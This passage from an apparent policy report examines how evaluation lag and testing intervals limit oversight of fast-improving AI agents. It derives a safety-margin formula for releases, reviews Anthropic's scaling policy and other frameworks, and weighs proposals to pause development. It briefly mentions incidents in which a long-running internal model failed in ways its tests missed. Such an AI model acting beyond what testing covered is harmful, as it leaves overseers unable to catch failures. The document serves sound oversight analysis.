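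The old model's successes are weaker evidence than the new model's own, because a newer model can do worse at a particular job. One compromise is to count each of the old model's clean runs as half a run, so that the new model needs 15 clean runs instead of 29. The weight should depend on how past upgrades affected performance, so a company that has never compared two models on this job has no good basis for choosing one half.

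Doing fewer runs saves money but not time, because the runs all happen at once. To save time, the company has to shorten them. A two-week test of the new model could miss serious failures even if all of the old model's came in its first ten days, because a better model may get past the early difficulties and fail later, at a point the old model never reached.

When the harness changes but the model doesn't, the length of the new test should depend on how soon the change would affect the agent's work. A one-day test may be enough for a new payment tool that the agent uses every hour. But a change to how the harness shortens the agent's history may make no difference until week three, so the company would have to repeat the four-week test even if it changed only a few lines of code.

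A serious failure should also reduce what an agent is permitted to do. OpenAI took a similar step when it paused its long-running internal model after incidents that its tests had missed.

### A safety margin for releases

A developer deciding on releases can allow for late results by acting before a model reaches the level that would cause concern. Let C be the time horizon at which concern begins, L the results lag, G the time from that result to the start of the next test, and D the doubling time. Then

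action level = C / 2^((L + G)/D)

Suppose concern begins at a 50% horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. Results take two months, the next test starts four months after that, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Over those six months the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.2, so the action level is about 50 hours. If a test finds a horizon of 50 hours or more, the developer should immediately restrict access, delay the next model or bring the next test forward.

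If the best models' 50% horizon is now about 40 hours, they would reach the action level in about five weeks.

This margin protects the developer only until the next test begins. When that test's result arrives two months later, the best model could have a horizon of 235 hours. If the developer uses new models before their results arrive, the calculation must also include the second lag, which lowers the action level to 34 hours.

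The same formula gives the latest safe start date for the next test. If a result shows a horizon of 80 hours, the next test has to start within 1.6 months of that result. If it shows a horizon of more than about 109 hours, the best model's horizon may already have passed 160 hours by the time the result comes out.

The 50-hour figure assumes that the growth rate stays the same, that the horizon is accurate, and that the test included the developer's best model, even if it is only in internal use. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different action levels:

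| Assumption | Action level |
|---|---|
| Original example | 50 hours |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 88 hours |
| Doubling time of 1.8 months | 16 hours |
| Measured horizon too low by a factor of 2.3 | 22 hours |

For attacks that need to succeed only once, the developer should set the level of concern using a much lower success rate than 50%. With the fairly flat success curve used earlier for an agent with a 40-hour horizon, a model at the 50-hour action level would already complete 160-hour tasks about 27% of the time. That is too unreliable for most businesses, but it could be enough for someone planning such an attack.

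The margin doesn't help if the horizon jumps abruptly. Suppose a model tests at 45 hours, just below the action level, and the developer then trains a much larger model with five times the horizon. The new model starts at 225 hours, so no test takes place between 45 and 160 hours. Testing every few months can't prevent this, so the developer also needs to test after any unusually large training run, before staff begin to rely on the new model.

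### Anthropic's attempt at a buffer

Anthropic tried to keep a margin of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, originally called for a sixfold buffer in training scale between the models it tested and the level of concern. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that it did not design its evaluations in one area to establish that buffer, and that it could not use its methods to predict one with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

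Anthropic also had trouble with the interval between tests. It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the shorter interval had forced the company's teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. This argument is reasonable, but a longer interval needs a larger margin. In the example above, extending the interval from three months to six lowers the action level from 61 hours to 34. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in the same revision because it considered the science too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

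More recently, Anthropic has used forecasts to decide whether it has reached a threshold. One threshold in the policy is met when the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier rate, with automated research as a plausible cause. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US financial regulators on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

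With a forecast, Anthropic could act before it had a model to test. But outsiders can't check the forecast without the company's internal data, and a developer under commercial pressure could just as easily forecast no change. Anthropic has also acknowledged that it did not always promptly notice when progress sped up, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

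### What triggers a new evaluation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest edition of the policy, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every public model and the internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The information could be seven months old by the time the next report is due, and the best models' horizon would have grown almost fourfold in that time if it kept doubling at the recent rate.

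To reduce this delay, Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The 30 days run from that decision rather than from the model's first use. The listed triggers for a separate analysis don't include a new harness that lets an existing model work for a month, although the next regular report should cover any risk the harness creates.

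Critics have questioned how much of this binds the company. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that a second framework Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy has no binding provisions on internal use.

Other developers and lawmakers use different triggers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are company policies like Anthropic's. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and SB 53 is a California law on the most capable models. The table describes the 2025 versions of these four:

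| Rules | What triggers an assessment | Whether internal use counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A frontier model for outside release, a substantial advance in agents, or a significant change in how people can use an existing model | Yes, for agents that substantially advance what AI can do |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular tests, or signs of an exceptional gain in ability | Yes, for large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
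| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Release on the EU market, trigger points during development, and updates at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions | In part: assessment begins during development, but the duties concern models meant for the market |
| California SB 53, 2025 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes: large developers send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months |

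New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows the Californian approach.

None of these rules, including Anthropic's, requires a test to last as long as the use it is meant to permit. A developer could test an agent for a day, sell it for work that lasts three months, and still comply with all of them. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists long-range autonomy as a research subject but sets no thresholds for it. Google DeepMind comes closest to the safety margin described above, because it sets alert thresholds to warn that a model could reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

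The policies change quickly. Anthropic put five versions into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, an average of about 34 days apart. A customer that depends on a particular promise should check the current text and write any requirement about test length into its own contract.

### The case for slowing down

If models improve faster than anyone can test them, one option is to slow their development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers should slow the growth of AI's abilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Anthropic has also warned investors that using AI in its research could speed up development beyond its ability to test models and put safety measures in place. Rodriguez adds that each generation leaves less time to check a model before it starts helping to build the next.

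At the end of November, Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* reports that safety work would be exempt and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and paused the general release of new frontier models.

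On the stock-ordering schedule, for example, 14 days is enough for the one-day test but not the one-week test. Sixty days is a week too short for the four-week test, but 90 days is enough. None of these periods would cover a 13-week test.

Delaying only the public release could make matters worse. Suppose a developer now releases a model every 73 days and agrees to wait for a test with a 21-week lag. If its research continues at the same speed, the time horizon will grow about 2.5-fold between releases instead of 1.6-fold. Customers will get bigger jumps in capability, and the developer's own staff will use untested models for longer. This is a good reason for a waiting rule to cover training and internal use as well, as Amodei's proposal does. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that developers would have to assess the risks before training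 a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either.

### Costs, competitors and delayed benefits

An ordinary business can fairly easily compare the cost of waiting with the risk. Suppose a new agent would save a company $10,000 a week and testing it takes eight weeks, so waiting costs $80,000. If a serious failure would cost $2 million and the test would catch half of such failures, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of a serious failure is above 8%. If the company can limit the possible loss to $200,000, the chance would have to be above 80%, so it should probably start using the agent under that limit and test it at the same time. Developers can't use this calculation to decide whether to release a model that might help someone build a weapon, because nobody has reliable figures for a catastrophe.

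Competition is a harder problem for developers. Anthropic's policy argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. By that estimate, a company that waited alone for a 21-week result could lose its whole lead over its American rivals.

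A law that applies to every leading developer would remove much of this disadvantage within one country, but it would do less about foreign competitors. Scientific American notes that the kind of pause Anthropic has suggested would need the leading developers to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that evidence. The magazine also quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that Anthropic's call is genuine and thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed. Anthropic's delay of its next model is some evidence against this, but Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

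Delay also harms people whom the new model would have helped. Amodei, who favours slowing down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People still have the existing models during a delay, so the loss is the difference between what the new model and the old one could do in those weeks. This may be small for office work and large for a medical project that only the new model can carry out. A regulator could reduce the loss by allowing supervised use in such projects while the longer tests continue.

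Some critics think that a few more weeks of testing would not be nearly enough. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the standard that Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate" and objects to the company racing towards superintelligence while trying to set a good example. More time helps only if evaluators have a test that could change the decision. Anthropic admitted in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like, so another two months of the same tests might not have helped much.

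The opposite worry is that if every release had to wait for a test as long as the longest possible use, the wait would keep growing as agents became able to work for longer each year. A regulator can avoid this by approving a model for a limited run time. For example, after the one-week test it could allow unattended runs of up to a week, then extend the limit when the four-week results arrive. Each test would have a fixed end date. If the results were still unclear by then, the existing limit would stay in place while the developer decided whether to pay for more runs.
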